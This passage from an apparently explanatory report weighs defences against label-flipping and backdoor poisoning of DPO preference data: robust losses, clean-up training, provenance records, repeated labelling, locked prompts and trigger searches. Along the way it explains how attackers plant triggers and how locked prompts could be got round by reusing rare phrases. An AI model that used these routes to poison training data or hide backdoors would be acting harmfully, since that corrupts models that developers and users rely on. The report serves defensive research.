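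rDPO did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack, where Dr. DPO did almost as badly. WDPO and KLDPO, two losses designed for changes in the kind of data, did best against the targeted attack. But they were almost as far from the clean policy when there was no attack (0.096 and 0.089), so their steadiness comes at a high price.

The penalised results look weaker still when measured by distance from the cleanly trained model's weights. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 away from those weights, while the paper's description of the attack implies that the reference model was only about 20.2 away before training began. By this measure, the best trimming defence limited the damage but recovered none of what the model would have learned from clean training.

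Smaller attacks are more realistic, and against them these defences can increase error instead of reducing it. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets, using a different measure of distance. With 5% of the labels flipped, DPO's error was between 0.010 and 0.015, while the methods with a penalty had errors between 0.023 and 0.039. The penalty reduced error on all three datasets only when at least 20% of the labels were flipped.

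Choosing $K$ is also difficult. The guarantee no longer applies if $K$ is lower than the number of flips, but setting it too high makes the developer discard honest data. With no flips and $K$ at 48,000, the error was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In a separate experiment, the team chose $K$ by comparing each trained policy with a clean one, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

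All of these experiments trained small policies on text representations from a frozen model, rather than training a language model, and the guarantees apply only to log-linear policies. On the 272-parameter network described earlier, Trim-K alone again did worse than DPO, and Trim-K with the penalty did better. The flips in these experiments had no trigger, so the results don't show whether trimming would stop a backdoor.

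### Cleaning up with later training

Developers could also leave the poisoned data in and hope that later training on clean data removes its effects. This can work when the clean data target the planted behaviour. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, training on clean harmlessness pairs almost eliminated a backdoor introduced during supervised fine-tuning.

This seems less likely when the later data concern something else. The poisoned model becomes the reference model for the next stage, so behaviour that the new pairs don't train against tends to remain. Olmo 3's sycophancy likewise persisted through later reinforcement learning.

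Clean-up training also needs a dataset that the developer trusts. A developer who has one could train on it from the start, unless it is too small to replace the suspect data. It is also hard to check whether the clean-up worked, because testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is still there.

### Controlling the data

Preventing attackers from changing the data avoids many of these difficulties. Developers can record where each pair came from, collect several labels for it, stop annotators from editing prompts, and test the finished model. Experiments have measured how easily ordinary tests miss backdoors. The benefits of the first three controls are harder to quantify, and the estimates below are calculations, not experimental results.

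#### Provenance and repeated labels

A provenance record shows who wrote each prompt and answer, who labelled the pair and who changed it later, but not whether they labelled it honestly. It is most useful after somebody discovers a bad contributor, because the developer can then remove everything that person supplied and retrain the model. It can also reveal how much of a dataset depends on a single source.

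Having several people label each pair can stop some attacks before they reach the dataset. With one label per pair, one dishonest labeller among 40 can corrupt 2.5% of the dataset. If three people label each pair and the majority decides, the dishonest labeller sees 7.5% of the pairs but needs one of the other two to make a mistake. At the error rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers, about one in six, at least one of the two honest labellers would err on 31% of pairs. The attacker could then still corrupt 2.3% of the dataset, so tripling the cost of labelling would give almost no protection.

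This defence works better on clear-cut pairs, which matter most because attacks on DPO that select which pairs to poison target them. If honest labellers mislabel only 2% of these pairs, the attacker succeeds on 4% of the pairs they see, or 0.3% of the dataset. Collecting extra labels only for pairs with a large margin under a trusted model would be cheaper. Comparing labellers with one another by topic could also expose someone who answers dishonestly on only one subject.

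Repeated labelling offers little protection against a publisher who poisons their own dataset. If an attacker writes a good answer that happens to praise a brand, honest labellers may well prefer it. They would also approve the altered images in Jian and Yang's attack, since the labels are correct.

#### Locked prompts

Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend protecting prompts from tampering, or checking them for malicious changes, when collecting preferences. A labeller who can't edit prompts can't add a trigger. Without a trigger, attacks that selected which pairs to poison had to poison 25% of the pairs instead of 0.5%. Locking prompts could therefore force an attacker to poison about 50 times as many pairs, although the team did not test this defence.

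Locking prompts takes little work where annotators only compare answers, because the developer can check each returned prompt against the original. It isn't possible where annotators hold their own conversations with the model, as they did for HH-RLHF. It also doesn't help if the publisher added the trigger before the developer downloaded the dataset. An attacker might also get around locked prompts by flipping the labels only on pairs whose prompts already share a rare phrase, which would then act as the trigger.

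#### Testing before release

Ordinary tests can catch poisoning that affects ordinary prompts. If a model behaves badly on 1% of such prompts, a test with 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But a test of any length will miss a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger, unless one of the prompts contains that trigger.

Testing every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, but the training data can narrow the search. A backdoor needs its trigger in many prompts, and even a 0.5% attack on the harmlessness data puts the same phrase in about 212 of them. A developer could list phrases that recur unusually often, add each one to a set of test prompts, and see whether the model's answers change. This would probably work best on the odd-looking triggers that were most effective in PoisonBench.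 It would be less likely to find a trigger that is an ordinary sentence or a date, because unpoisoned prompts also contain many of those.
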